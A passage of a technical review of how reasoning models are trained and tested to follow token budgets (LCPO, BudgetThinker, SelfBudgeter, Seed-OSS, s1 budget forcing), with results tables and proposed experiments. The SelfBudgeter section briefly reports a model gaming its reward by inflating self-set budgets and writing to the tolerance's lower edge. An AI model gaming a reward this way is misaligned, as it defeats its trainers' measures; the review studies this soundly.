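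The model's own stopping behavior hardly changed. Before the special training, 99.17% of responses on HMMT reached an answer within 16,000 tokens, and afterward 98.75% did. The researchers counted a response as finished when it contained a boxed answer, which doesn't quite show that the model then produced an end token. They argue that rewarding only stretches that finish on time would normally encourage early stopping, but that this is harmless here because the software starts another turn after the model stops.

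The outer program therefore now decides when the work as a whole stops. Total use rose in proportion to the number of turns, because later turns did not become much shorter. Even a problem solved in the first turn goes through the other eleven, where the model usually verifies earlier results. This may suit an operator who wants reliable termination, since the work ends after a set number of turns, but the model has not learned when a problem deserves more work.

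Not every stretch has to finish. Shortening the stretches to 8,000 tokens for the original model left about 20% incomplete but did not change accuracy, presumably because the summary preserved enough progress. At 4,000 tokens, nearly half were incomplete and accuracy fell. Summaries also work poorly for problems that require a long search, because a short summary cannot list everything the model has already tried.

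An outer program can give the model some influence over when it stops, although the program still sets the stopping condition and enforces a limit. In another test, the researchers put their model inside a program that repeatedly asks it to grade and revise its own solutions. The program ends when the model gives a solution a perfect grade, or after six rounds at most. On HMMT, this arrangement scored 74.6% when the model also used summaries to write its solutions.

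### Where the models stop at larger budgets

These methods all concern test-time scaling, but they leave the choice of a stopping point to different parts of the system.

| Method | Largest budget in training | Largest budget in tests | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | 16,000 | 32,000 | The model or the token limit; shares not reported |
| Toggle | A budget for each problem, then the maximum length | No comparison across budgets | Usually the model, earlier than before |
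| Anytime reasoning | 8,000 or 16,000 | Same as in training | The model or an interruption |
| Reasoning Cache | 16,000 per turn | 16,000 per turn, up to 512,000 in total | The model ends nearly every turn; the program ends the sequence |

Only e3 offers evidence that a model can benefit from extending a single response past its training cap. If accuracy rises between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, some responses must reach the right answer after the point where training would have cut them off, so the model has not learned to stop at a fixed length within the cap. The gain does not show how the model behaves on problems it cannot solve. Setlur and colleagues suspect that their base model's tendency to repeat itself in very long responses limits further improvement, which suggests that some of those responses may not end properly.

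Their goal also does not address this case. In their simplified model of repeated attempts, successful learning means never choosing to stop until the right answer appears. On a problem it cannot solve, a model following that rule continues until an external limit stops it.

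## Models trained to obey a token budget stated in the prompt

The methods in the previous section help a model use extra tokens, but none of them gives the model its token budget. Length controlled policy optimization (LCPO), which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, puts a token budget in every training prompt and makes part of the reward depend on it.

### The LCPO reward

Aggarwal and Welleck started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that had already learned to reason about mathematics under a cap of 24,000 tokens. They trained it with GRPO for 700 steps, adding "Think for N tokens" to each problem and choosing N uniformly at random between 100 and 4,000. The training cap was also 4,000 tokens, but no software enforced N itself. For a response of n tokens, the reward is

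- 1 − 0.0003 × |N − n| if the answer is correct;
- −0.0003 × |N − n| if it is wrong.

Suppose N is 3,000. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens misses the target by 2,000 and earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a wrong answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0. A correct answer earns more than 0 unless it misses the target by at least 1/0.0003, or about 3,333, tokens. Since neither N nor the response can exceed 4,000 tokens, a miss that large is possible only when the two are near opposite ends of the range.

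Missing the target by 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.03, but GRPO can still train length strongly because it rescales the differences between attempts at the same problem. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy problem are correct, but four miss the target by 100 tokens and four by 500. Their rewards are 0.97 and 0.85, which standard GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. Four correct and four incorrect answers of equal length would give the same advantages. Length alone therefore determines the advantages when all attempts succeed or all fail, while correctness dominates when only some succeed.

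When every attempt in a group fails, a plain cap provides no learning signal. LCPO still gives higher rewards to the failures whose lengths are closest to N, so the model is also trained to stop on time on problems it cannot solve.

The penalty depends on how many tokens a response is from the target, not the percentage. A response that is half the requested length loses 0.06 if N is 400 and 0.54 if N is 3,600, so the incentive to be proportionally accurate is much weaker at small targets. N also varies independently of the problem. Otherwise, training could not separate a rule that uses the stated budget from a fixed habit.

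Aggarwal and Welleck call the resulting model L1-Exact. They trained it for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum. The example prompts on Aggarwal and Welleck's project page are "Think for exactly 512 tokens" and "Think for maximum 1024 tokens". For a maximum, the reward is

- 0.5 + 0.0003 × (N − n), but never below 0 or above 1, if the answer is correct;
- 0 if it is wrong.

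With N at 2,000 and a weight of 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000, and it earns nothing once it runs about 1,667 tokens over. (This weight is the one given for the exact reward, and the calculation assumes that it stayed the same.) The maximum is therefore soft, and shorter correct answers earn more even well below it. Unlike the exact reward, this formula gives every wrong answer the same score, so it doesn't teach the model to stay within the maximum on problems it never solves.

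### What the L1 models did

Aggarwal and Welleck tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens and allowed responses of up to 8,000. On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the target. Truncation cannot explain this match, because the limit was more than twice the largest target. A fixed habit cannot explain it either, because the responses became seven times longer when only the number in the prompt changed. For a first demonstration on one small model, this is strong support for the stated-budget hypothesis.

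Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512, so the extra length was not just padding. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, L1-Exact added 104,976 and 186,624 incorrectly, got 391,600, and answered 625.6. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the correct answer, 540.

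Length control reduced accuracy only slightly compared with a baseline version of the starting model, trained under the same 4,000-token cap but without stated lengths. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower than the baseline, mostly because it did worse on the AIME. L1-Max matched the baseline, often with as few as half the tokens L1-Exact used.

The table gives length errors as a percentage of the target. The general reasoning tasks were science questions from GPQA and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The general knowledge task was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The last two columns are for L1-Exact after 500 more training steps.

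| Tasks | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.01 | 18.44 | 3.15 | 10.04 |
| General reasoning | 21.22 | 31.37 | 10.89 | 16.77 |
| General knowledge | 40.54 | 42.61 | 23.57 | 33.48 |

The mean error compares the average length with the target, so responses that are too long cancel out responses that are too short. If the target is 1,000 tokens and half the responses are 700 tokens long and half are 1,300, the mean error is zero, although every response misses by 30%. The root-mean-square error squares each miss before averaging and then takes the square root, so misses can't cancel, and the error in this example is 30%. L1-Exact's 18% on mathematics corresponds to a typical miss of about 660 tokens at a target of 3,600, which is much less precise than "3%" suggests.

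On general knowledge questions, the two figures are nearly equal, so most responses must have missed the target in the same direction. Aggarwal and Welleck found the largest errors at high token targets, and they suggest that long reasoning is mostly unnecessary on such questions. L1-Exact probably stopped well short of the target when a question needed no more reasoning.

Training L1-Exact for longer nearly halved its root-mean-square error on mathematics but left the mean error about the same, so the mean alone doesn't show the improvement. It also lowered accuracy slightly at high budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suspect that the longer-trained model was less able to write more on harder problems. If so, some of the original model's accuracy came from departing from the requested length.

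All four targets lie within the range used in training. With 128 problems per step, 700 steps would use each whole number from 100 to 4,000 about 23 times on average. The experiment therefore shows interpolation between familiar budgets and transfer to unfamiliar subjects. It gives no evidence about budgets of 8,000 or 30,000 tokens, and prompts that state a false budget or none need separate tests.

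### How the choice of measure affects the result

Later papers measure obedience in other ways, and the results are hard to compare. The table shows how three imaginary models would score with a stated budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Lengths of responses | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Within the budget | Within 20% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
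| Half 500, half 1,500 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always 300 | −70% | 70% | 100% | 0% |

A model that always writes 300 tokens would stay within a budget of 2,000 or 10,000 even though it ignores the budget. That may be enough for someone who only wants to limit costs. But we can't tell from the share of responses within budget whether a model uses the stated number unless we also know how its response length changes with the budget.

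### Marking the budget during generation

An L1 model gets no information about its budget after the prompt, so it has to track its own token count. Its errors could come from miscounting, or from continuing even though the count is roughly right.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses software to track how much of the token budget the model has used. The prompt asks for an answer within B tokens, and as the model writes, the software inserts a special marker token at each eighth of the budget. If B is 4,000, a marker appears every 500 tokens. The same eight markers work for any budget, whereas numbered markers every 50 tokens would require 200 different ones for a budget of 10,000. In tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, markers at each eighth led to higher accuracy than markers at fixed intervals or no markers. The gap between response length and budget also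 closed faster during training with the markers.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates 41,000 example solutions, each with a budget equal to its length rounded up to the next multiple of 50. The second uses GRPO with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally a random mixture of the four. A correct answer earns 0.7, the right format earns 0.15, and length earns up to another 0.15 according to

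0.15 × [1 − γ × ((B − n) / B)²], with a minimum of 0,

where γ is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. A response that uses half its budget keeps three-quarters of the length reward. One that runs over by a quarter loses all of it. Since length can never cost more than 0.15, a correct answer always beats a wrong one in the same format.

The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 responses that the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within each budget, at three points in its reinforcement learning.

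| Training so far | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
| Budgets reduced in steps to 2,000 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Random mixture added | 79.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Later training on smaller budgets raised the share of responses that fit within 6,000 tokens from 76% to 97%, although no prompt in that training mentioned 6,000. The simplest explanation is that the model became briefer in general, regardless of the stated budget. Only the random mixture, which varies the stated budget from batch to batch, gives the model an incentive to use that number.

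After the mixture, more responses ran past 2,000 tokens, while accuracy with a budget of 10,000 rose from 85.2% to 87.4%. Both changes would be expected if the model had begun to treat the budgets differently, but the accuracy gain is only 11 problems. Wen and colleagues also found that BudgetThinker's responses fill more of their budgets than those of ThinkPrune, a method that trains models to be brief without any markers. This is better evidence that BudgetThinker uses the number.

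Even with markers, a fifth of the responses exceeded the 2,000-token budget, so losing count of tokens is probably not the only reason models overrun. The overruns did not leave questions unanswered in these tests, because the software cut off the reasoning at the budget and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer. The 10,000-token budget was above the range used in reinforcement learning, but the first stage of training had included solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, and most responses would probably fit within such a loose limit anyway.

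### Budgets that the model sets for itself

A user who has to choose a token budget must guess how hard the problem is. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model make that estimate instead. The model writes a whole number between two budget tags, then its solution. If the user fills in the number, the model starts with the solution. SelfBudgeter has no markers, so the model again has to keep its own count of tokens.

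The model first learns the format from correct solutions, written by itself and by a stronger model, with each solution's actual length given as its budget. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a correct answer earns a reward between 0.5 and 1 and a wrong one between −0.5 and 0, depending on how well the length fits the budget. The reward drops by 0.4 if the budget is larger than the original model needed to answer the same problem correctly. A correct answer in the right format therefore earns at least 0.1, which is always more than a wrong one earns.

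The reward accepts lengths within a tolerance of the budget, and correct answers earn the most at the lower edge, which is 500 tokens for a budget of 1,000 and a tolerance of 50%. The model learned to exploit this by inflating its budgets late in training and writing responses near the lower edge. Li and colleagues addressed this by starting with a very loose tolerance and steadily reducing it to 10%.

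The version that followed the budget most closely kept 96% of its responses within 50% of the budget, and 65% within 20%. It had learned the format from easier problems, and it solved 63% of the problems on a mathematics test. A version that had learned the format from harder problems solved 74%, but only 78% of its responses were within 50% of the budget. As with L1-Exact, the model that followed its budget more closely was less accurate.

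These figures measure how well the model predicts its response length as well as how well it obeys the budget. The model sees the problem before it chooses a number, so the number and the response length can match because both reflect how hard the problem looks. Having the user choose the number is a better test. Li and colleagues set 13 budgets between 50 and 2,000 tokens, and the average length rose steadily with the budget. But they describe the slope as only moderate, and the relationship differed between easy and hard problems. They suggest using a formula to convert the desired length into a suitable budget, which could correct the average length but not the variation around it.

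The model followed budgets it chose itself more closely than budgets set by someone else. On MATH-500, each additional token in a self-chosen budget corresponded to about one additional token in the response. The difference is probably due to training, which always used budgets that came from the problem or the model's estimate of it. The model never had to solve an easy problem with a large budget, or a hard one with a small budget, that someone else had picked.

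### Two reruns of LCPO

*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward that adjusts response length to problem difficulty without a stated budget. The reward penalizes long correct answers on problems the model usually solves and favors them on problems it usually fails. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the average response on simple word problems from 812 tokens under GRPO to 203, but left responses to the 2024 AIME at about 8,000 tokens. Accuracy on both sets of problems was the same as under GRPO.

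Wu and colleagues reran LCPO for comparison, with targets from 128 to 10,000 tokens. As the model used more tokens, accuracy soon leveled off on easier mathematics problems but kept rising on AIME problems. The paper does not report how far output lengths were from the targets, so the rerun shows that LCPO can be applied to larger targets, but not that the model obeyed them as well as L1-Exact obeyed smaller ones.

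Wu and colleagues kept the weight of 0.0003, but the wider range allows larger penalties. In the original range, a correct answer earned at least about −0.2. Now suppose N is 9,000 and the model solves an easy problem in 1,000 tokens. The correct answer earns 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, while a wrong answer of 9,000 tokens earns 0. At large targets, the reward can therefore favor a padded wrong answer over a short correct one. A penalty based on the percentage missed, like BudgetThinker's, would avoid this.

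Li and colleagues repeated the L1-Max training on a different model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a stated maximum of 3,600 tokens, its responses averaged 572 tokens on grade-school problems and 1,753 on MATH-500. They averaged 5,214 tokens on the 2025 AIME, 45% over the maximum. The average also exceeded the maximum on GPQA and on a set of difficult commonsense problems.

The reward used to train L1-Max may explain why the model exceeded its limit on AIME. It got only 18% of the problems right, and a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so training did little to limit length on problems like these. A few runaway responses could also account for much of the excess. The original L1-Max might not behave the same way, but the rerun shows that a model can stay far below its maximum on easy problems and still exceed it on hard ones, where an operator most needs the limit to hold.

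### Models without this training

Most independent measurements from 2026 are of general-purpose models that were not trained with LCPO or a similar method. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under a stated number of tokens on grade-school math problems.

| Model | Tokens requested | Average tokens used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
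| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded a stated budget of 256 tokens on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that the stated budget did not control the length and that operators should enforce a limit instead. That is sound practical advice, but the stated budget did have some effect. Quadrupling it made the reasoning 70% longer in the smaller model and 42% longer in the larger one. In both models, the reasoning length seems to have been a compromise between the stated budget and the length the problem required.

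The same data show that a model can easily appear to obey a budget when the budget is generous. At 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B stayed within the limit on 84% of the problems, a higher share than BudgetThinker achieved at 2,000 tokens on harder problems.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) gave seven open models programming tasks and told them to use at most 8,000 tokens for reasoning, while the software allowed 32,000 tokens in total. The instruction clearly helped only OLMo3-7B, whose share of responses with more than 8,000 reasoning tokens fell from 36% to 22%. Most of the others changed much less, and one got worse.

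Repetition may be part of the reason, since a number in the prompt may have little influence on a model that is repeating the same passage. When the models had no stated budget, 94% of the responses that used up all 32,000 tokens without closing their reasoning were stuck in a loop. However, Qwen3-32B kept most of its accuracy when Twist and colleagues gave it the token budget, whereas it lost 17 to 19 percentage points when they gave it vaguer instructions to be concise or to consider only a few key aspects of the task.

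Very small budgets are even harder to obey. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), which studies compressed prompts and answers, models had to answer in 15 tokens, and 99% of the answers were longer. The software cut them off at 20 tokens and the average was 19.8, so the test can't show how long they would have been without the cutoff.

A model can also appear to disobey a budget that never reached it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set limits on reasoning through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it. But each model used about the same number of tokens at every setting, including zero, and the gateway's documentation doesn't explain what happens to the limit for open models, so the models may never have received it.

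Newer and much stronger models also leave large budgets partly unused. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on accounting tasks with budgets of $1 to $50 per task. It converted each budget into tokens and stated it in the system prompt. At $50, the models used 64.7% of the budget on average, only moderately more tokens than at $10. The budget was also a cap, so staying within it doesn't show that the models obeyed the prompt. The modest increase suggests that they mostly stopped when they considered the task done, and that stating a budget five times larger had little effect on that judgment.

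## What happens when the stated budget is removed, false or outside the trained range

The models in the previous section almost always received a stated budget within their training range. In ordinary use, someone may leave the budget out, state one that doesn't match the enforced limit, or ask for one far above the training range. Few experiments cover these cases. The most direct experiment is in an appendix to Zavidnyi and colleagues' study of budget internalization.

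### Removing a statement that was true in training

They trained Qwen3.5-4B under caps of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, in separate runs from their main experiment. This time every training prompt stated the real cap in the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget", placed right after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. They then tested each model on AIME problems with and without its sentence. The software allowed 64,000 tokens in both cases, so the sentence was false during testing.

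| Model | Budget stated in the test | Mean length | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 27,300 | 76.1 |
| Base model | 4,000 | 23,400 | 76.1 |
| Base model | 16,000 | 23,400 | 77.2 |
| Trained with "4,000" | None | 5,600 | 52.2 |
| Trained with "4,000" | 4,000 | 2,500 | 38.3 |
| Trained with "16,000" | None | 10,600 | 65.0 |
| Trained with "16,000" | 16,000 | 9,300 | 59.4 |

Most of the shortening in the two trained models doesn't depend on the sentence stating the budget. With that sentence, the first model's responses were 24,800 tokens shorter than the base model's usual length. With no mention of a budget in the input, they were still 21,700 tokens shorter, which made them about a fifth as long as the base model's. For the second model, the difference was 18,000 tokens with the sentence and 16,700 without it.

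The external-limit hypothesis fails here again, since both models had room to return to 27,000 tokens and did not. The fixed-habit hypothesis explains most of the result, but it wrongly predicts no change when the sentence is removed. For the model trained at 4,000 tokens, including the sentence more than halved the length and lowered accuracy by 14 points. The stated-budget hypothesis predicts this when the stated number is too low, because the model stops early and misses answers that it had room to find.

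The sentence had a much weaker effect on the model trained at 16,000 tokens. It shortened responses by 12%, about the same as in the base model (14%), so there is no sign that training made this model more responsive to the statement. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, or about ten responses if each model wrote 180 as in the main experiment.

It is also unclear whether any of these models used the number in the stated budget. The base model averaged 23,400 tokens whether the stated budget was 4,000 or 16,000, so it evidently reacted to the mention of a budget but not to its size. Verma's Qwen3 models did react somewhat to the number, but the requested lengths were close to what the grade-school problems needed, whereas both AIME budgets were well below what the AIME problems needed.

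The identification problem also arises here, because each model was trained with only one number. It could have learned to use the number, or merely to be brief whenever the sentence appears. Giving the 4,000-token model the 16,000-token sentence would help distinguish these explanations, but Zavidnyi and colleagues tested each trained model only with its own number.

The paper does not make clear whether the researchers cut off responses at the stated budget during the test. It describes the models trained with the sentence as "mechanically truncated at the stated budget", which probably refers to training, because the same appendix gives the test limit as 64,000 tokens for both conditions. If the researchers also truncated test responses at the stated budget, that could explain the whole difference for the 16,000-token model, but probably not all of it for the other model. In the main experiment,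 a model trained under the same cap without a statement of the budget still averaged 3,150 tokens with a budget of 4,000, well above 2,500.

### Where the statement stands in the prompt

A model might ignore a stated budget because of where it appears. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore tried putting the sentence stating the budget in the user's message, in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and at the start of the reasoning. They tested the base model with stated budgets of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens in each position. They also trained one model for each position under a 4,000-token cap, then tested it with the sentence in the same position and without the sentence. The enforced limit in these tests was 32,000 tokens.

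They report that the alternative positions had only a marginal effect on length and accuracy in both base and trained models. This could mean that moving the sentence changed little, in which case the earlier result does not depend on its position. It could also mean that the sentence itself had little effect in the other positions, in which case the drop from 5,600 to 2,500 tokens is less general than it looks. Neither reading suggests that a better position would have made the budget control reliable.

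Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that telling a model its budget may reduce budget internalization, because the cap then becomes a condition visible to the model. Stating a single true budget during training did not achieve this. With the budget sentence removed, the 4,000-token model was still 24 points less accurate than the base model. It wrote slightly more than the models trained under the same cap without a statement (5,600 tokens against 4,970) and was slightly more accurate (52.2% against 48.1%). This might mean that a little of the brevity had become tied to the sentence, but one training run is only weak evidence. Training on several budgets might work better, but Zavidnyi and colleagues leave that to future work.

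### Tests missing for models trained on many budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck's LCPO training used many different length targets, but every prompt contained one, and none exceeded 4,000 tokens. This leaves open what the model does with no target or with a larger one.

*L1: Controlling How Long A Reasoning Model Thinks With Reinforcement Learning* reports no test with the budget removed or set outside the trained range. Its comparison "without length constraints" uses a separately trained model, not L1 with the instruction removed. Both kinds of instruction used to train L1-Max contain a number. The closest result to a test outside the trained range is a count of reasoning words in responses of 4,096 tokens, 2% above the largest training target. According to the paper, further training with a longer context should let L1 match the original model's accuracy at full length, but this does not predict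 how the current model would respond to a larger budget.

A request for 8,000 tokens would test two abilities. The model would have to treat 8,000 as more than 4,000, although no training prompt requested that many tokens. It would also have to keep reasoning usefully past 4,000 tokens, where LCPO training always cut it off. L1's starting model had trained under a cap of 24,000 tokens, so L1 may have kept the second ability. Failure alone would not show which ability was missing.

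Apparently no published experiment has trained a model on a range of stated budgets for a single response, then stated a budget well above that range and measured the response's length. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues tested budgets absent from training, but on multi-turn tasks where the software updated the remaining budget at every turn. Wen and colleagues' test of BudgetThinker at 10,000 tokens did not exceed the trained range, because the training examples included solutions of up to that length.

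### ROI-Reasoning: more room than in training

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model at one stated budget and tested it at larger ones. The model receives three math problems together, one each from a grade-school, a competition and an AIME-level set, and answers them in order. All three problems share one token budget, which the prompt states and the software enforces.

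The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, first learned to label each problem with the expected length of its solution before solving it. The options were fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, more than 512, or too hard to attempt, in which case the model writes "NA" and moves on. Reinforcement learning followed, always with three problems and a budget of 1,024 tokens per episode. An answer earned a point only if it was correct and its actual length matched the label.

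The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum on exams with easy and hard problems in mixed order. The base model is the same Qwen model before either stage, given instructions about the budget.

| Problems | Budget | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 11.0 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 1,024 (as in training) | 20.0 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 23.1 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 22.6 | 38.0 |
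| 4 | 1,024 | 18.7 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 1,536 | 22.7 | 39.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 1,536 | 20.7 | 41.0 |

The trained model kept its lead at every budget, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that what it learned about allocating tokens carries over to new budgets. That is fair as a claim about scores, but the trained model gained almost nothing from the extra tokens. On exams with four or five problems, raising the budget from 1,024 to 1,536 tokens added about half a point to its score, compared with about four points for the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model without this training, also benefited from the extra tokens, rising from 40.7% to 53.0% on the four-problem exams.

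A flat score could mean that the trained model stopped at the same point as before, wrote more without solving more, or had already solved every problem it could. The base model's score did not rise between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens either, so the problems may have been too hard or too easy for a larger budget to matter. Zhao and colleagues give no response lengths for budgets above 1,024 tokens, and the stated and enforced budgets always changed together. The results therefore show that a larger budget did not hurt the score, but they do not show where the model stopped or whether it responded to the stated budget.

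When the budget was halved to 512 tokens, accuracy on exams that put the hard problems first went from 10% to 11% on the first problem, from 41% to 39% on the second, and from 61% to 43% on the third. This pattern would appear if the model wrote exactly as before and its response was cut off at 512 tokens. A model that had adjusted to the smaller budget might be expected to spread the loss more evenly or to skip more of the hard problems at the start. The reward did little to encourage adjustment, since the labels refer to fixed numbers of tokens and the training budget never varied.

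In one failure at 512 tokens, the model skipped a hard first problem and labeled the second as needing fewer than 256 tokens. The second problem was to find the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11. The model tried 10001, 11111, 12221 and so on. Neither the stated budget nor its own estimate made it stop, and it was still listing candidates at 18881 when the software cut it off. It never reached the third problem, a simple sum.

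### Seed-OSS: a defined meaning for a missing budget

Developers of a deployed model have to decide what a missing budget means. ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* (2025), a model card for a Chinese family of open models, describes a 36-billion-parameter version for general use that accepts a "thinking budget". If the user sets no budget, the model thinks with no stated limit. If the user sets the budget to 0, the model is instructed to answer directly.

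When it reasons under a token budget, Seed-OSS keeps its own running count of the tokens it has used. In an example with a budget of 512 tokens, it writes partway through its reasoning that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left. It reports again at 258 and 393 tokens, then writes that the budget is exhausted and begins its answer. In BudgetThinker, outside software inserts these reports instead. Because Seed-OSS has to estimate the count, an error in its reports could change when it stops.

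The chat template, a script that turns the user's message and settings into the model's input, sets how often these reports should appear. According to *Update readme, chat_template (#4)*, the interval is 128 tokens for a budget of 512, 256 for 1,024, 512 for 2,048 and 4,096, and 1,024 for 8,192 and 16,384. The same script replaces a missing budget with −1, the code for no limit. In ByteDance Seed's *Update readme, chat_template (#16)*, a budget between the listed sizes takes the interval of the next size up, so a budget of 3,000 would mean a report every 512 tokens.

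This lets the model take an unfamiliar number as input but does not guarantee that it will stay within that budget. The model card advises users to choose multiples of 512, because the model was trained extensively on them, and to replace anything below 512 with 0. *Seed OSS 36B*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, repeats the rule for a missing budget. The advice suggests that ByteDance's developers trust the trained values more than those in between, though they don't publish a comparison.

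The model card reports how scores change with the budget. On harder tests such as AIME and LiveCodeBench, the model reasons at greater length and its score rises with the budget. On IFEval, a simpler test of following instructions, the reasoning is shorter and the score fluctuates. The card does not report how close the lengths came to the budgets, how often responses ran over, or how the length without a budget compares with that of a model never trained on budgets. The rising scores show that larger budgets help on hard problems, but give little evidence of how precisely the model follows them.

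"No limit" also refers only to the stated budget. By default, the example program on the model card sets an unlimited thinking budget but stops generation after 4,096 new tokens. With these settings, the model isn't prompted to be brief, so its response to a hard problem could easily break off before the answer.

### Experiments that would fill the gaps

Several useful tests need no new training, because the models are public. Researchers could give Zavidnyi and colleagues' two models each other's sentences. They could run L1-Exact with no length instruction, then ask it for 6,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, keeping the software limit at 32,000 every time. They could ask Seed-OSS for 3,000 tokens, which lies between trained values, and for 32,768, which is twice the largest trained value.

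A fuller experiment would train one model under caps drawn at random between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, independently of the problem, and state each cap truthfully. A small share of the prompts would state no cap and have one high enough that the base model rarely reaches it. These prompts would take a lot of compute because the base model's responses are so long, but they would let the model learn to treat a missing budget differently from a small one. The experiment would also train a second model under the same caps without stating them, to show how much of any shortening comes from the caps alone.

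The test would hold the enforced limit at 64,000 tokens and vary only the stated budget: none, 2,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. It would need problems on which the base model writes well over 16,000 tokens, because responses to easy problems may be short whatever the budget. A model with a fixed stopping habit would write about the same amount each time. A model that had learned to use the stated budget only within its trained range would write more at 8,000 than at 2,000, but no more at 16,000 than at 8,000. If a model continued to write more at 16,000 and 32,000, and solved more problems, its stopping rule would extend beyond the budgets used in training. A final condition, in which the prompt states 8,000 tokens but the software stops generation at 2,000, would show how often a model that follows the stated budget hits a lower, unstated limit.

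## Forcing models to stop or continue, and looking inside them

A model that stops early after training under a cap may still be able to reason for longer, or it may have lost that ability. Its ordinary responses cannot show which is true, because they end before the difference would appear. Researchers have therefore forced models to stop sooner or continue longer than they otherwise would, and have examined their internal computations for signs of how long they will reason.

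### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 examples of written reasoning from a Google model, then used software to control how long it reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning token at a chosen limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that token and adds "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish, but after the software adds "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

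*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, to mean a penalty on long responses during reinforcement learning.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the software blocked the end of the reasoning twice and added different words.

| Text added | 2024 AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Forced, no text | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
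| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, and adding "Wait" once helped the model solve one more of them. Further insertions raised the score to 56.7%, a gain of another problem, before it leveled off at six insertions. Blocking the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. When the software blocked the token without adding text, the model solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500, so the way the software prolongs the reasoning affects the result.

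When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt without enforcing it, the model stayed within the limit in only two of five test runs. They report that it could not count tokens reliably even after being trained to do so. Stating a number of reasoning steps did not control the length either, because the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer. Their model had learned only by imitation, and they left open whether budget forcing would work better after reinforcement learning.

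### Qwen3's thinking budget

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a forced-stopping feature in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The user sets a thinking budget, and the software halts the reasoning when it reaches that length. The software then inserts a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, saying that time is short and the answer must come from the reasoning so far. Because this sentence appears only at the cutoff, the model cannot pace its reasoning to fit the budget.

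Qwen3's developers write that this ability "is not explicitly trained but emerges naturally". They trained the model on some examples with full reasoning and others with an empty reasoning section, and they believe that a model that can handle both can also answer from partial reasoning. That is plausible, but the mixture may not be necessary, since the s1 model could also answer after an interruption even though its 1,000 training examples came with full reasoning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano directly on truncated reasoning.

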